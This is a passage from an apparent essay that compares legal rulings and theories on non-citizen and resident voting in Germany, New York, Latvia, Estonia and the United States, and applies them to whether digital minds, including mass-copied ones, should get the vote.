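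Under the German constitution, all state authority emanates from the people, and the Court had to decide who the people are. It rejected the all-affected principle, holding that the clause does not require the state to have the approval of those whom its decisions affect. Authority has to come from "a group of human beings bound into a unity", which the judges identified as German nationals and certain others whom the constitution treats as Germans. (The Court was contrasting Germans with foreigners and had nothing else in mind when it wrote "human beings", though a defender of barring digital minds might cite the phrase.) Because towns and boroughs also exercise state power, the judges held that the same people had to elect their councils, and that an election in which foreigners took part could not give even a borough assembly democratic authority.

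Neuman thinks this is a persuasive reading of the constitution, but points out that the judges barely tried to justify what they took it to require. Opponents of the two laws had argued that foreigners might not know local conditions, might give in to pressure from abroad, or might vote for bad policies and then leave. The Court endorsed none of these arguments, perhaps because they would also have counted against letting foreigners vote in universities and trade unions, which Germany had long accepted.

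The Court conceded that democratic ideals favour political rights for people who live under a state's power for the long term, but said that the way to achieve this was through nationality law. If too many permanent residents could not vote, the legislature could make it easier for them to become German, though the Court did not order it to do so.

Germany reformed its nationality law in 2000, but Tabbara, a Berlin lawyer, reports that the share of the population without German nationality rose from 7.0 per cent in 1990 to 13.1 per cent in 2021. Part of that rise must come from recent arrivals, so the figure does not show how many long-settled residents still lacked German nationality. When Bremen's parliament asked the constitutional lawyer Ulrich Preuß in 2012 for advice on extending the vote, he replied in *Rechtsgutachten über die rechtlichen Möglichkeiten der Freien Hansestadt Bremen*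 (2012) that naturalisation law deals with individual circumstances and cannot cope with permanent foreign residence on a mass scale. About 45,000 of Bremen's 547,000 inhabitants came from outside the European Union and could not vote in any election there.

Preuß also argued that the reasoning of 1990 had lost its foundation in 1992, when Germany amended its constitution to let citizens of other EU countries vote in local elections. If a Dane could help elect a council in Bremen, he reasoned, a single people no longer elected every level of government. Bremen's constitutional court disagreed in 2014 and followed the earlier rulings. Turks in Germany, many of whom were born there, still need German nationality to vote in local elections, but a newly arrived Dane does not.

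### Fossella v. Adams

New York City tried something similar on a larger scale. In December 2021 its council passed a bill letting non-citizens who were permanent residents or had permission to work in the United States vote for mayor, council members and other city officers after living in the city for 30 days. Neither the outgoing mayor nor his successor signed or vetoed the bill, so it became law, and Republican officials sued the same day.

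The state constitution provides that "every citizen shall be entitled to vote" if he or she is 18 and has lived in the area for 30 days. The city argued that these words guaranteed a vote to citizens and left it free to add other people. In *Fossella v. Adams* (2025), Chief Judge Wilson held that they also excluded everyone else. He wrote that the city's reading would let a town give the vote to thirteen-year-olds. The constitution also requires officials to check proof of citizenship and refers to "elections by the citizens", which would be odd if other people could vote too. Judge Rivera, dissenting, answered that drafters who meant "only citizens" would have written it. But she thought the city should have held a referendum before changing its elections like this, so she too would have struck down the law.

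Rivera put the number of people affected at over 800,000, or 27 per cent of the city's 3.1 million immigrants. Supporters gave a similar estimate, according to ABC News' *New York's top court blocks NYC from letting noncitizens vote*, and a coalition that had campaigned for the law estimated 900,000, according to Newsday. Rivera's figure is a share of all immigrants, so it seems to include some who are too young to vote. If 800,000 people had registered alongside the city's roughly five million existing voters, they would have made up about 14 per cent of the electorate. That is enough to decide many elections, but only if most of them vote the same way, and they may not, since they come from all over the world. The city never put the law into effect.

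Wilson gave no reason why a state should restrict the vote to citizens. He did not need one, since he was interpreting a constitution that New Yorkers can amend, and he was careful to describe it "as it stands today". Both courts explained what their constitutions require but not why the requirement is fair, so the two rulings only weakly support citing citizenship as a precedent for excluding digital minds.

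### Places where non-citizens have voted

The citizenship requirement has also had exceptions. At New York's 1894 constitutional convention, some delegates wanted Congress to stop non-citizens from voting anywhere in the country. They listed sixteen states that allowed it and complained that subjects of foreign powers could "change the course of government". The convention rejected their resolutions, partly because other delegates thought it rude to criticise other states' constitutions. Non-citizens continued to vote in some states until the 1920s, and Arkansas was the last to end the practice, in 1926. Many of these states had let non-citizens vote only if they had formally declared that they intended to become citizens, so immigrants there voted on the way to citizenship. A few American towns, including Takoma Park in Maryland, now let non-citizens vote in local elections.

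New Zealand goes much further. Since 1975 it has let permanent residents of any nationality vote in national elections after a year's residence, though they cannot stand for Parliament. The country's Bill of Rights guarantees the vote only to citizens, in words much like New York's, but Parliament has always treated that guarantee as compatible with letting non-citizens vote.

More countries let foreigners vote in local elections than in national ones. *The persistence of debates on voting rights for foreign residents in Germany*, published by Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb), reports that about 30 countries let foreign residents vote in some elections. In the German debate before 1990, one scholar argued that democracy loses its legitimacy when it separates the vote from nationality. New Zealand, which lets permanent residents vote, is a reason to doubt this, since few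 people would call it less democratic than Germany. But New Zealand can extend the vote this widely because it controls who may settle there, and nobody can add a million permanent residents to its population in a week.

### Self-definition and Dahl's objection

The best-known American defence of the citizenship requirement comes from *Cabell v. Chavez-Salido* (1982), a case about jobs, not voting. Three permanent residents of Los Angeles County had applied to become deputy probation officers, posts that California reserved for citizens. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Justice White wrote that excluding foreigners from the basic processes of government is "a necessary consequence of the community's process of political self-definition". He reasoned that a community has to settle who belongs to it before it can govern itself, and that foreigners are by definition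 outside it. White took it for granted that a state may keep foreigners from voting, and extended that reasoning to probation officers because they exercise power over the public.

White was right that somebody has to settle who belongs, because a people cannot vote on who its members are unless it already knows who may take part in that vote. But he relied too much on the words "by definition." A foreigner is someone the state has not made a citizen, so saying that she cannot vote because she is outside the community only repeats that the state has not let her in. It doesn't explain why the state has kept her out, which may well be what she is asking.

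In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that every people may define itself as it likes. On this view, a society that excluded women, or the members of one religion, could still be a democracy if it sincerely thought them unfit. Robert Dahl replied in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that this leaves no difference between a democracy and an oligarchy. A few hundred party leaders who held fair votes among themselves and ruled everyone else could call themselves the people and their government a democracy. Dahl thought Schumpeter had confused being democratic towards those who have the vote with being democratic towards everyone the government rules. He proposed that the electorate should include all adults subject to the laws, except people who are only passing through and people proved to be mentally incapable.

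Neuman's example of Kuwait shows that Dahl's worry is realistic. Before the Gulf War of 1991, foreigners made up most of Kuwait's population, and many had been born there. If every Kuwaiti citizen, male or female, had been able to vote, Kuwait would have been a democracy on Schumpeter's view, even though most residents would have had no vote.

Self-definition has an ugly history in the United States as well. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) the Supreme Court held that Black Americans whose ancestors had been slaves could not be citizens, because the founders had not counted them among the people. From 1790 federal law also restricted naturalisation by race, at first to "free white persons". In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled that Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan and had lived in the United States for about twenty years, could not naturalise because he was not white. Congress removed the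 last racial bars to naturalisation in 1952. Until then, a state that gave the vote to all adult citizens and nobody else also kept some immigrants from voting because of their race, even though its election law did not mention race.

Whether the citizenship requirement is racist depends on who can become a citizen, so it is too hasty to say that hardly anyone calls it racist. Defenders of self-definition can accept this and still keep most of what they want. They can argue that a people may choose its members within limits, one of which is that it may not rule over people permanently without offering them a way to become citizens.

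### The claim of settled residents

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer defends a position of this kind in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He allows a state wide freedom to choose whom to admit, subject to some duty to help people in desperate need, but almost no freedom to refuse citizenship to people who have come to live and work there. Guest workers obey the laws, pay taxes and do jobs that citizens would rather avoid, and a government that can deport them has little reason to listen to them. Walzer compares their hosts to a family with live-in servants. He argues that citizens who want foreign workers must be willing to accept them as fellow citizens, or else find a way to get the work done themselves.

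Walzer thinks that guest workers' agreement to the terms when they came is enough for a contract but not for a government, because people who live under changing laws need a continuing say in them. He does not deny that the workers knew the terms and came freely, or that many earned far more than they could have at home. His argument seems right for those who stay for decades, but it is less convincing for someone who comes to pick fruit for one summer, whom Dahl would presumably class as passing through.

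Walzer says that a legislature must offer residents the chance to join the electorate by naturalising, whereas the German Court said only that it could naturalise them. The political theorist Sarah Song argues in *Democracy and Noncitizen Voting Rights* (2009) that people who live under a state's coercive power without a voice in it have a complaint, and that the state can respond either by making citizenship easier to get or by giving them the vote without it. The vote without citizenship would help a resident who cannot afford the naturalisation fees or who would have to give up her old nationality, but unlike citizenship, it would not protect her from deportation.

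Rainer Bauböck, an Austrian political theorist, would use both remedies, at different levels of government. He thinks people have a claim to belong to a political community if their own freedom and well-being depend on how it fares over time. A tourist has no such stake in a country, even though she has to obey its laws while she is there. For national elections, Bauböck accepts citizenship as the test, as long as settled immigrants can naturalise. For town elections, he thinks residence should be enough, because people move in and out of towns freely and don't have to apply for local citizenship. His view is close to Preuß's and contrary to that of the German Court, which insisted on one people at every level.

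These accounts differ on whether a resident should get the vote with citizenship or before it, but none allows a state to make her wait forever. In *Why Voting Rights Matter*, Ceva and Mazzola (2026) argue that waiting deprives her of a share of authority, even if the government treats her well. Voters in a democracy make decisions that bind one another, so each has a small share of authority over the others and is subject to theirs. A resident without a vote is subject to her neighbours' authority but has none over them. She can march or join a union, but neither gives her a share in those decisions.

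Ceva and Mazzola do not conclude that every migrant should have a vote. They take seriously the argument that new arrivals may not speak the language or know what the parties stand for. They also mention the philosopher Michael Dummett, who was generally sympathetic to migrants but worried about swamping in extreme cases. A waiting period gives newcomers time to learn the language and the parties' positions, but it only postpones swamping.

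### A vote in another country

Another defence of the requirement is that foreigners can already vote in their own countries. A Frenchwoman who lives in New York can vote for the president of France. If New York gave her a vote too, she would have two when most of her neighbours have one.

A French citizen living abroad who could also vote where she lives would have two votes, but in different elections. Her French vote gives her no influence over the people who run her children's school or police her street. Neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle treats influence in one place as a substitute for influence in another. States do not seem very worried about double votes either, since many let their citizens hold a second nationality and vote in both countries.

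Stateless residents are a better test of whether this defence gives the real reason for the requirement. Several million people worldwide are stateless, meaning that no country recognises them as nationals. Some lost their nationality when a state broke up, as happened to Latvia's non-citizens, and others inherited statelessness from their parents. A stateless man who has lived in Munich since childhood cannot vote in Germany and has no other country to vote in. If foreigners lacked the vote because they had one elsewhere, electoral law would make an exception for him, but it generally does not.

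The exclusion of stateless residents must therefore rest on something else, presumably the idea that they have not yet joined the people. As Walzer would expect, a 1954 United Nations convention requires its parties to make naturalisation easier for stateless people, as far as possible. Having no other country strengthens their claim to join the one they live in.

### Digital minds as foreigners

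Every digital mind would start out like the stateless man in Munich, with no home country in which to vote, so nobody could tell it to vote there. Unlike him, it would also have no route to citizenship under present law. People become citizens through birth on a state's territory, through their parents, or through naturalisation. The Fourteenth Amendment, for example, makes citizens of persons "born or naturalized in the United States". A digital mind that engineers started up on a server in Ohio was not born there in any sense the drafters intended, and no office would accept its application for naturalisation.

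An emulation might be an exception. If engineers scanned the brain of a German citizen who then died, and the law treated the emulation as the same person, it would presumably keep her nationality. But if they ran two emulations from one scan, courts or legislators would have to decide which one was the citizen, or accept that she had become two citizens.

The citizenship requirement is defensible when settled residents can meet it. Ozawa could not, because the law did not allow him to become a citizen, so the fact that digital minds are not citizens is not enough to justify excluding them. A bar that no digital mind could ever escape, however long it lived under the state's laws, has more in common with the old racial limits on naturalisation than with the rule that keeps a newly arrived Frenchwoman from voting. Defenders of the bar can fairly answer that those limits rested on racial prejudice,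 while the ease of copying digital minds is a fact. But that answer moves the argument from membership back to the concern that copies would swamp the electorate.

Shulman and Bostrom note that states favour their own citizens over foreigners, although they are discussing welfare, not votes. They also point out that a test of closeness to our communities would not exclude digital minds who work among us, which weakens the argument that digital minds would never be close enough to us to count as members. A digital mind that had taught at a school in Bremen for ten years would know more of its neighbours than many German voters do. Bauböck's test might also admit it, if its freedom and well-being depended on how the country was governed.

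Walzer's argument is especially strong for digital minds created to work. Unlike guest workers, who at least chose to come, they have no say in being created, so their makers cannot claim that they accepted the terms. A maker might design a mind to be content with the terms, but designed contentment is poor evidence of consent. If Walzer is right, and if digital minds can be owed what guest workers are owed, a state should not let anyone create them for their labour unless it is ready to offer them citizenship.

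A state that accepts this but wants to avoid swamping could naturalise digital minds at a limited rate, as countries limit the number of visas they issue. In the copying example, suppose the state admits 10,000 of the 1,500,000 copies as citizens each year while the human electorate stays at 1,000,000. After n years the copies' share of the electorate is n/(n + 100), which is 9.1 per cent after 10 years, 20 per cent after 25 and 50 per cent after 100. The last copies would get the vote in year 150, when the copies' share would reach 60 per cent, the same as it would have been without the quota.

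So the quota delays the point at which the copies can decide an election, and the length of the delay depends on how evenly the humans are divided. If the humans all vote one way, the copies cannot outvote them for a century. If the humans split 52 to 48 against the copies' candidate, the copies decide the election from the fifth year. A state could instead cap the copies' share of the vote rather than the number admitted each year. To hold that share at 20 per cent, the state would stop admitting copies after 25 years, having admitted 250,000, and would permanently exclude the other 1,250,000.

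Europe has a precedent for treating 20 per cent as a danger point. When the European Commission proposed letting nationals of one member state vote in local elections in another, it included an exception for countries where such foreigners exceeded 20 per cent of the population. Neuman calls it the Luxembourg exception because it was meant for Luxembourg. It allowed such a country to postpone these foreigners' voting rights, but not to refuse them forever. By 2015 nearly half of Luxembourg's residents were foreigners, and the government asked voters whether those who had lived there for ten years should be able to vote in national elections. About 78 per cent said no. Luxembourgers had reason to fear losing their majority, but they could also point out that anyone who wanted a national vote could apply for citizenship.

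A quota would also have to cover citizenship that new citizens pass on. In countries like Germany, children inherit nationality from their parents. If a naturalised mind's copies inherited its citizenship in the same way, the first mind admitted could pass citizenship to the other 1,499,999 in an afternoon. If the law instead treated exact copies as one person, a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom leave open, one naturalisation would cover them all, but they would presumably share a single vote.

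Deletion would reduce the number of digital voters. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace obsolete minds with newer ones very often. If each naturalised copy ran for only five years, the register would never hold more than 50,000 of them at once, or 4.8 per cent of the electorate, and the quota would remain effective indefinitely. But this would require somebody to keep switching citizens off, which a state that took their citizenship seriously could hardly allow.

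It also matters whether the state limits entry or citizenship. Countries normally ration entry, but not citizenship for people who have lived there long enough to qualify. If all 1,500,000 copies are already running and working under the state's laws, a quota of 10,000 a year makes them wait about 75 years on average, which puts them in the position of Walzer's guest workers. A state that licensed the creation of 10,000 copies a year, and let each naturalise after five years, would be treating them much as New Zealand or the United States treats immigrants. The shares would be the same as before, but five years later.

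Under either version, the quota could later be changed, because copies who have become citizens can vote on it. After 25 years of the original scheme, 250,000 of the 1,250,000 voters would be copies. If they all wanted a higher quota, they would need the support of just over 37.5 per cent of the human voters. Immigrants who naturalise can also vote to let in more immigrants, but they come from different places and disagree about immigration, as other voters do.

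## Latvia and Estonia after 1991

After 1991, Latvia and Estonia withheld the national vote from a large part of their populations because those people or their parents had settled there under Soviet occupation. Soviet policy had brought them there, much as a copy of a digital mind exists because someone else decided to make it.

The Soviet Union annexed Latvia and Estonia in 1940 and, apart from a German occupation during the war, ruled them until 1991. On one day in March 1949 it deported 2.3 per cent of Latvia's inhabitants. Workers, soldiers and their families moved in from other Soviet republics. Ethnic Latvians fell from about three quarters of Latvia's population before the war to 52 per cent in 1989.

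### Latvia's restored citizens

In October 1991 Latvia's parliament restored the rights of everyone who had been a citizen before the occupation of June 1940, and of their descendants. Because the test was ancestry rather than ethnicity, a Russian whose grandparents had been citizens of pre-war Latvia qualified, but a woman born in Riga in 1965 to parents from Leningrad did not.

Three judges who dissented in the European Court of Human Rights' *Savickis and Others v. Latvia* (2022) put the excluded share at roughly 30 per cent of the population in 1990. That was some 800,000 people in a country of about 2.7 million. Many of them had voted in the March 1991 plebiscite that backed independence, but they could not vote in independent Latvia's elections.

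A 1995 law gave those with no other nationality a special status, "non-citizen", which lets them live in Latvia permanently and protects them from removal. Non-citizens cannot vote, even in town council elections. There were 326,735 of them in 2011 and 222,847 in January 2017. At the start of 2022 they made up 9.7 per cent of the population, according to Strasbourg Observers (2022), a blog on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

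### Staged naturalisation

For almost three years after the restoration, excluded residents had no general way to naturalise. The citizenship law that parliament first passed, in June 1994, included an annual quota. International bodies objected, the president sent the law back, and parliament removed the quota. The final law admitted applicants in stages. People born in Latvia could apply from 1996 if they were aged 16 to 20, and in the following years if they were older. People born elsewhere had to wait until at least 2001, and those who had arrived after the age of 30 until 2003. Applicants had to pass examinations in the Latvian language, the constitution and the country's history, and swear an oath of loyalty.

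Few of the non-citizens who could apply for citizenship did so. In June 1998 Latvia's parliament abolished the stages for applying and allowed children born in Latvia since August 1991 to non-citizen or stateless parents to become citizens. Opponents forced a referendum on repealing these changes. On 3 October 1998, 53.9 per cent voted to keep them, a majority of about 71,000 votes. Only citizens could vote in the referendum, so the existing electorate chose to make it easier for non-citizens, still about a quarter of the population, to join it.

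In Latvia, non-citizen parents at first had to request citizenship for their child. From 2013 one parent's request was enough, and since 2020 a child born to non-citizens has been a citizen from birth unless the parents choose another nationality. The 2020 change affected only a few dozen newborns a year.

Adults have been slower to become citizens. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, reported in 2018 that about 1,000 people a year were naturalising in Latvia, although 98 per cent of applicants eventually passed the examinations. In earlier surveys, non-citizens had mentioned the language requirement and the fees as obstacles. By 2016, many instead gave visa-free travel to Russia or a better Russian pension as their reason for not applying, and others refused because they thought Latvia should have made them citizens automatically.

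Non-citizens in Latvia could gain the vote through naturalisation, but a great many never did. Their number fell by nearly 104,000 between 2011 and 2017, and naturalisation can account for only a small part of that. Most of the others must have died, emigrated or taken another nationality. About 40 per cent of those who remained were 60 or older.

### State continuity

Latvia's defence is that the annexation of 1940 was illegal, so the Latvian state never ceased to exist in law. Its citizens therefore remained citizens, and the parliament of 1991 restored their use of rights they had never lost. The settlers had come under the laws of an occupying power, which could not make anyone a member of the Latvian people. International law forbids an occupier to move its own population into occupied territory, and Latvia argued that treating the settlers as though they had been citizens all along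 would condone this.

The European Court considered part of this argument in *Savickis*, a case about pensions. Latvia counted years worked elsewhere in the Soviet Union towards the pensions of citizens, but generally not towards those of non-citizens. The Court found by ten votes to seven that this was not unlawful discrimination. It accepted that Latvia's aim of not approving the occupier's immigration policy after the fact was legitimate, and the three dissenters already mentioned agreed that such an aim could be. The judgment supports the view that a state need not ratify what an occupier did to its population, but because the case did not concern the right to vote, it leaves open how long the state may keep settlers from voting on that ground.

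The continuity argument explains why the settlers were not already citizens in 1991, but not why Latvia should not have made them citizens then. Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had also annexed, claims legal continuity too, yet a 1989 law let nearly all its permanent residents choose citizenship. About 80 per cent of Lithuania's people were ethnic Lithuanians, so they had much less reason to fear being outvoted.

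This suggests that swamping was a large part of Latvia's concern. A bloc of 30 per cent of the electorate needs only about 29 per cent of the remaining voters to win. Latvia's settlers were not such a bloc, since many had supported independence, but Latvians who had just got their country back could not be sure how the settlers would vote. A defence based on swamping is respectable, but it depends on the number of settlers and how they are likely to vote, while the argument from continuity applies however many settlers there are.

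### Criticism from European bodies

The OSCE is a security organisation to which nearly all European states belong. Throughout the 1990s, its High Commissioner on National Minorities pressed Latvia to abolish the stages, simplify the examinations, and give citizenship to children born in Latvia who would otherwise be stateless. Latvia adopted much of this advice in its 1998 changes. In 2006 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly urged Latvia to consider letting non-citizens vote in local elections, but they still cannot.

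By 2018 the racism commission was making only modest requests of Latvia. It praised the country's free language classes and recommended more places, because the classes filled up quickly. Strasbourg Observers criticized the whole arrangement, objecting that people whose families had lived in Latvia for generations had to apply for citizenship at all. It said they were second-rate citizens in practice.

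Latvia argued that anyone who remained a non-citizen had chosen to, so the ease of naturalisation matters to its defence. The three dissenters in *Savickis* replied that this argument would be fair only if citizenship had been fairly easy to get since independence, and that the majority had ignored years of international criticism on that point. Their reply is convincing for the 1990s. Under the original timetable, a man of 45 who had come to Riga at 35 could not have naturalised before 2003, however good his Latvian was. The dissenters' reply is less convincing for someone who has since chosen visa-free travel to Russia over Latvian citizenship.

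### Estonia's local vote

Estonia also restored citizenship to its pre-war citizens and their descendants, which left about a third of the population without it. But its 1992 constitution let every permanent resident vote in local elections, whatever their nationality. Rait Maruste, an Estonian lawyer and former judge of the European Court, writes in *Narrowing the Estonian Electorate* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the drafters hoped this would help integrate people who had lived there for decades. Residents could naturalise after eight years if they learned Estonian. By 2021 only about 60 per cent of the Russian-speaking population held Estonian citizenship.

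In November 2024, more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 61 members of Estonia's parliament proposed restricting who could vote in local elections. International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, described the first draft as aimed at Russian and Belarusian citizens on grounds of national security. The draft kept the vote for stateless residents and for citizens of EU and NATO countries. About 83,500 Russian citizens lived in Estonia, and roughly a third of them had voted in local elections before.

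Parliament passed the final version of the amendment, which went further, on 26 March 2025 by 93 votes to 7. Citizens of non-EU countries, including Ukrainians and Americans, lost the local vote on 9 July 2025. Stateless residents, who number about 60,000 according to Maruste, could still vote in the local elections that October but lost the right on 1 March 2026. President Alar Karis signed the amendment, but The Baltic Times' *Estonian president promulgates constitutional amendment* (2025) reports that he complained parliament should first have analysed its possible far-reaching effects.

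Maruste defends the change mainly by appealing to allegiance. A Russian citizen owes Russia loyalty and may owe it military service, and Estonia's parliament declared Russia a state sponsor of terrorism in 2022. Local councils run schools and send members to the electoral college that chooses the president when parliament cannot agree on one. Estonian World's *Third-country nationals lose the right to vote in Estonian local elections* lists this indirect influence on the presidency among the things the amendment was meant to stop.

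Even if concerns about allegiance justify taking the vote from Russian citizens, they cannot justify taking it from stateless people, who owe loyalty to no foreign state. Maruste argues for excluding stateless people because they have chosen to remain stateless, often so that they can travel freely to both Russia and the EU. That choice may be a reason to press them to naturalise, but it does not make them a security risk.

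In Kohtla-Järve, a town in the north-east, foreigners from outside the EU made up 28.8 per cent of permanent residents, or 48.3 per cent together with stateless people. The town council challenged the amendment and lost nine days before the October elections. In *Review of the constitutionality of the Act Amending the Constitution* (2025), the Supreme Court of Estonia held that parliament had followed the proper procedure and that a democracy may reserve the vote for citizens. A council could sue only to protect its own constitutional position, not the rights of its residents, so the court did not have to decide whether individual Russian residents of the town were a threat to Estonia.

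While Estonia was narrowing the vote for adults, it was making citizenship easier for children to get. A government bill of May 2026 required only one parent of a stateless child born in Estonia, instead of both, to have lived there for five years. The bill would help up to ten children a year, according to ERR News' *Government moves to end stateless policy for children born in Estonia*. Parliament passed it by 60 votes to 15 (Teige 2026, *Estonia Opens a Path to Citizenship*).

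### When somebody else decided that a newcomer should exist

A defender of barring digital minds from voting could adapt the Latvian argument. Suppose a hostile neighbour secretly makes the 1,500,000 copies in the copying example, on servers inside the country. If the state registered them to vote, the neighbour would have chosen the country's next government. The human voters never agreed to the copying, just as Latvians never agreed to Soviet immigration policy, and they can refuse to let a wrong done to them determine who governs them.

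This argument applies only if somebody has wronged the state. If a company makes the copies under a licence, or the legislature has never passed a law on copying, the state would not be approving an occupier's policy by including them. The copies would then be more like Germany's guest workers, whom the state itself recruited.

The newcomers can also have a stronger claim because others decided that they should come. The dissenters in *Savickis* saw no reason to blame individuals for conforming to Soviet policy, especially as the authorities had often assigned people to jobs in other republics. One of the applicants, Vladimirs Podoļako, was born in Vladivostok and came to Latvia in 1951, when he was three. Another first worked there in 1987, when she was 41. The pension rule treated them alike, although she had probably had some say in where she lived and he, at three, had none.

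A copy is even less responsible for its presence than Podoļako, because it did not exist before the copying. The hardest case is an emulation that orders 1,500,000 copies of itself to win an election. Each copy would remember giving the order and would probably still want the result. If the copies are the same person as the original, they can hardly complain of bearing the consequences of someone else's scheme. But if each copy is a new person, it has only inherited the memory of another person's decision.

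A state can refuse to reward whoever copies digital minds and still owe something to the copies. It can probably do both by delaying the copies' votes until their maker can no longer benefit from those votes. The Soviet Union, which had organised the settlement in Latvia, dissolved in December 1991, although many Latvians feared that Russia would take its place. A company might last for decades and be able to alter its copies throughout. That would justify a longer wait, but the wait should end when the copies are out of the company's control. The bar on voting by digital minds has no end date, so this reasoning does not support it.

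Latvia's government described the settlers' non-citizen status as temporary, and in 1998 the country's citizens voted to make naturalization easier. Anyone who cites Latvia as a precedent for excluding digital minds therefore has to offer them a path to the vote that gets easier with time.

But widening the path to citizenship was safer for Latvia than it would be for a state facing mass copying. The number of Soviet-era settlers was fixed once the occupation ended, many of them were old, and each had to learn Latvian separately. If one digital mind learned Latvian and the constitution before anyone copied it, all 1,500,000 copies could pass the examinations on the same day. The copies would not grow old, and new ones could keep appearing. Latvia's example supports offering a path to citizenship, but a state that followed it would also have to control copying or limit how many copies could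 naturalise each year.

Estonia's security argument could apply to some digital minds. A foreign government that could rewrite a mind's goals would have far more control over it than Moscow has over a Russian citizen in Narva, which would be a good reason to deny it the vote. An emulation that no government or company could alter would be more like Estonia's stateless residents, and anyone who wanted to exclude it would need a different argument.

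## Residence rules in the United States, Canada and Britain

Most of the people Latvia and Estonia excluded had lived there for years. Residence rules instead exclude people who live elsewhere or have just arrived, most of whom can get the vote by moving or waiting a few weeks. Some governments have used such rules to deny people the vote for much longer, and courts have had to decide what a residence rule is for.

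### A sergeant in El Paso

The sergeant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Carrington v. Rash* (1965) joined the army from Alabama in 1946. In 1962 he moved to El Paso, Texas, where he bought a house, lived with his wife and two children, ran a small business and paid property tax. He commuted to an army post in New Mexico. Texas conceded that he meant to stay for good. But its constitution let members of the armed forces vote only in the county where they had lived when they joined, so he could not vote in Texas until he left the army.

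Texas worried that soldiers from a large base could outvote the small town next to it, and that a commander who disliked the local police or the teaching in local schools might get his men to vote his way. Soldiers might also vote down bonds and keep property taxes low because they would soon leave and didn't want to pay for the town's future. Texas added that the army could send any of them elsewhere at any time, so it was reasonable to treat them all as people passing through.

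Justice Stewart, who later defended the age and residence limits in his *Kramer* dissent, wrote the opinion striking the rule down. He said Texas could insist that every soldier on the register really lived there. But soldiers who did live there had the same right to representation as their neighbours, and a state could not exclude part of its population from voting "because of the way they may vote". Texas also did not need to presume that all soldiers were transients, because its officials already checked the residence of students, hospital patients and civilian federal employees individually, and its divorce courts regularly decided whether a particular soldier had made his home in the state.

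Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, thought that the presumption was true of the vast majority of soldiers from other states and that finding the few exceptions was not worth the expense. He was probably right about the numbers, but the sergeant was one of the exceptions, and the presumption denied him a vote whatever evidence he could produce.

### Tennessee's waiting periods

James Blumstein moved to Nashville on 12 June 1970 to teach law at Vanderbilt University, and tried to register to vote on 1 July. Nobody doubted that he lived in Nashville, but the registrar turned him away because Tennessee required voters to have lived in the state for a year and in the county for three months by election day. Blumstein sued, argued his own case, and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972).

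In *Dunn v. Blumstein*, Justice Marshall distinguished between requiring voters to live in a place and requiring them to have lived there for a certain time. The Court accepted the first requirement, which Marshall thought might be necessary to preserve the basic idea of a political community. But a waiting period excludes people who already live there, so Tennessee had to show that its waiting period was necessary to serve a compelling interest. When Marshall wrote in *Hill v. Stone* three years later that residence was an exception to this test, he can only have meant the requirement to live in the place.

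Tennessee said that its waiting periods prevented fraud by outsiders who might come in for an election, swear that they were residents and decide the result. Marshall replied that Tennessee relied on the voter's oath, and that someone willing to lie about living in Nashville would also lie about having lived there for a year, so the waiting period stopped only honest people. The state already closed its register 30 days before each election, which gave officials time to check homes, jobs and driving licences and to compare their lists with those of other places. Marshall thought 30 days was "ample" and three months was too long. Tennessee also had at least six criminal laws against voter fraud.

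The state's other justification was that it wanted informed voters who shared the community's interests. Marshall treated the demand for shared interests as a demand that voters hold the local point of view, which *Carrington* had already ruled out. Tennessee didn't require lifelong residents to be informed, and it let residents who were away vote by post even if they had lost touch with local affairs. Someone who registers within weeks of moving probably follows politics more closely than most people. Most campaigning also took place in the last month before an election, so voters hardly needed a year's residence to learn what the candidates stood for.

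Tennessee also warned in its brief that students and soldiers could "completely dominate elections" in some towns and then move away, leaving permanent residents with the consequences. Marshall suspected that the state really wanted to exclude people for their opinions. He may have been too quick to dismiss the worry, since one can object to people voting on decisions they won't have to live with, whatever their opinions. But a one-year wait is a poor remedy, because a student on a four-year course could still vote for three years.

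In dissent, Chief Justice Burger also argued from an accepted limit: making newcomers wait a year was no worse than making children wait 18. Either rule excludes some responsible people and admits some irresponsible ones. He thought no law would ever satisfy the majority's test. He had a point about the voting age, as the New Zealand government found when it had to justify 18 with evidence, but the Court upheld a waiting period within a year of his dissent.

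That case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marston v. Lewis* (1973). After *Dunn*, Arizona had adopted a 50-day residence requirement and closed its register 50 days before elections. Its registrars were mostly volunteers, who made an average of 1.13 mistakes per registration. County staff had to correct these while also running the autumn primaries. The majority accepted that the state needed 50 days to produce accurate lists for state and local elections. Marshall, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Arizona should train its volunteers better. In a Georgia case decided the same day, the Court upheld another 50-day cutoff but said it approached "the outer constitutional limits". The accepted American waiting period therefore lasts weeks, and its purpose is to let officials finish their paperwork.

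### Living just outside the city

Holt was a small community on the edge of Tuscaloosa, Alabama. State law gave the city police powers over everyone living within three miles of its boundary, so Holt's residents had to obey the city's speed limits, building code and ban on nude swimming. The city's court could punish them, and their businesses paid it licence fees at half the normal rate, but they could not vote in city elections. Tuscaloosa had 65,773 residents, and another 16,000 or 17,000 people lived in the three-mile zone, so about a fifth of the people under the city's police powers had no city vote.

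In *Holt Civic Club v. City of Tuscaloosa* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against residents outside the city who wanted to vote in its elections. Justice Rehnquist wrote that a government may reserve its elections for people who live inside its borders, and that a city's decisions always affect its neighbours. A rubbish dump on the city's edge may harm people outside more than a speed limit does, yet nobody thinks that everyone near a dump should vote in the city that built it.

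Rehnquist's example is a good objection to the all-affected principle, but the all-subjected principle also supported Holt's residents, because the city could fine them. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that there is a clear difference between people whom a city governs and people who merely feel the effects of its decisions. He thought the border was arbitrary here, because Alabama could just as well have drawn it around the whole area that Tuscaloosa policed.

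Justice Stevens, who joined the majority, gave a better reason for the result. Holt's residents voted for the county, state and federal officials who controlled most of their daily lives, including the state legislators who had created the arrangement. Tuscaloosa did not run their schools, tax them as residents or zone their land. Rehnquist accepted that the case might be different if a city governed its neighbours exactly as it governed its own residents. He also distinguished *Evans v. Cornman* (1970), in which the Court had protected the right to vote of people living on a federal research campus in Maryland. Maryland had claimed that they were not residents, although the campus was inside the state and they paid many of its taxes.

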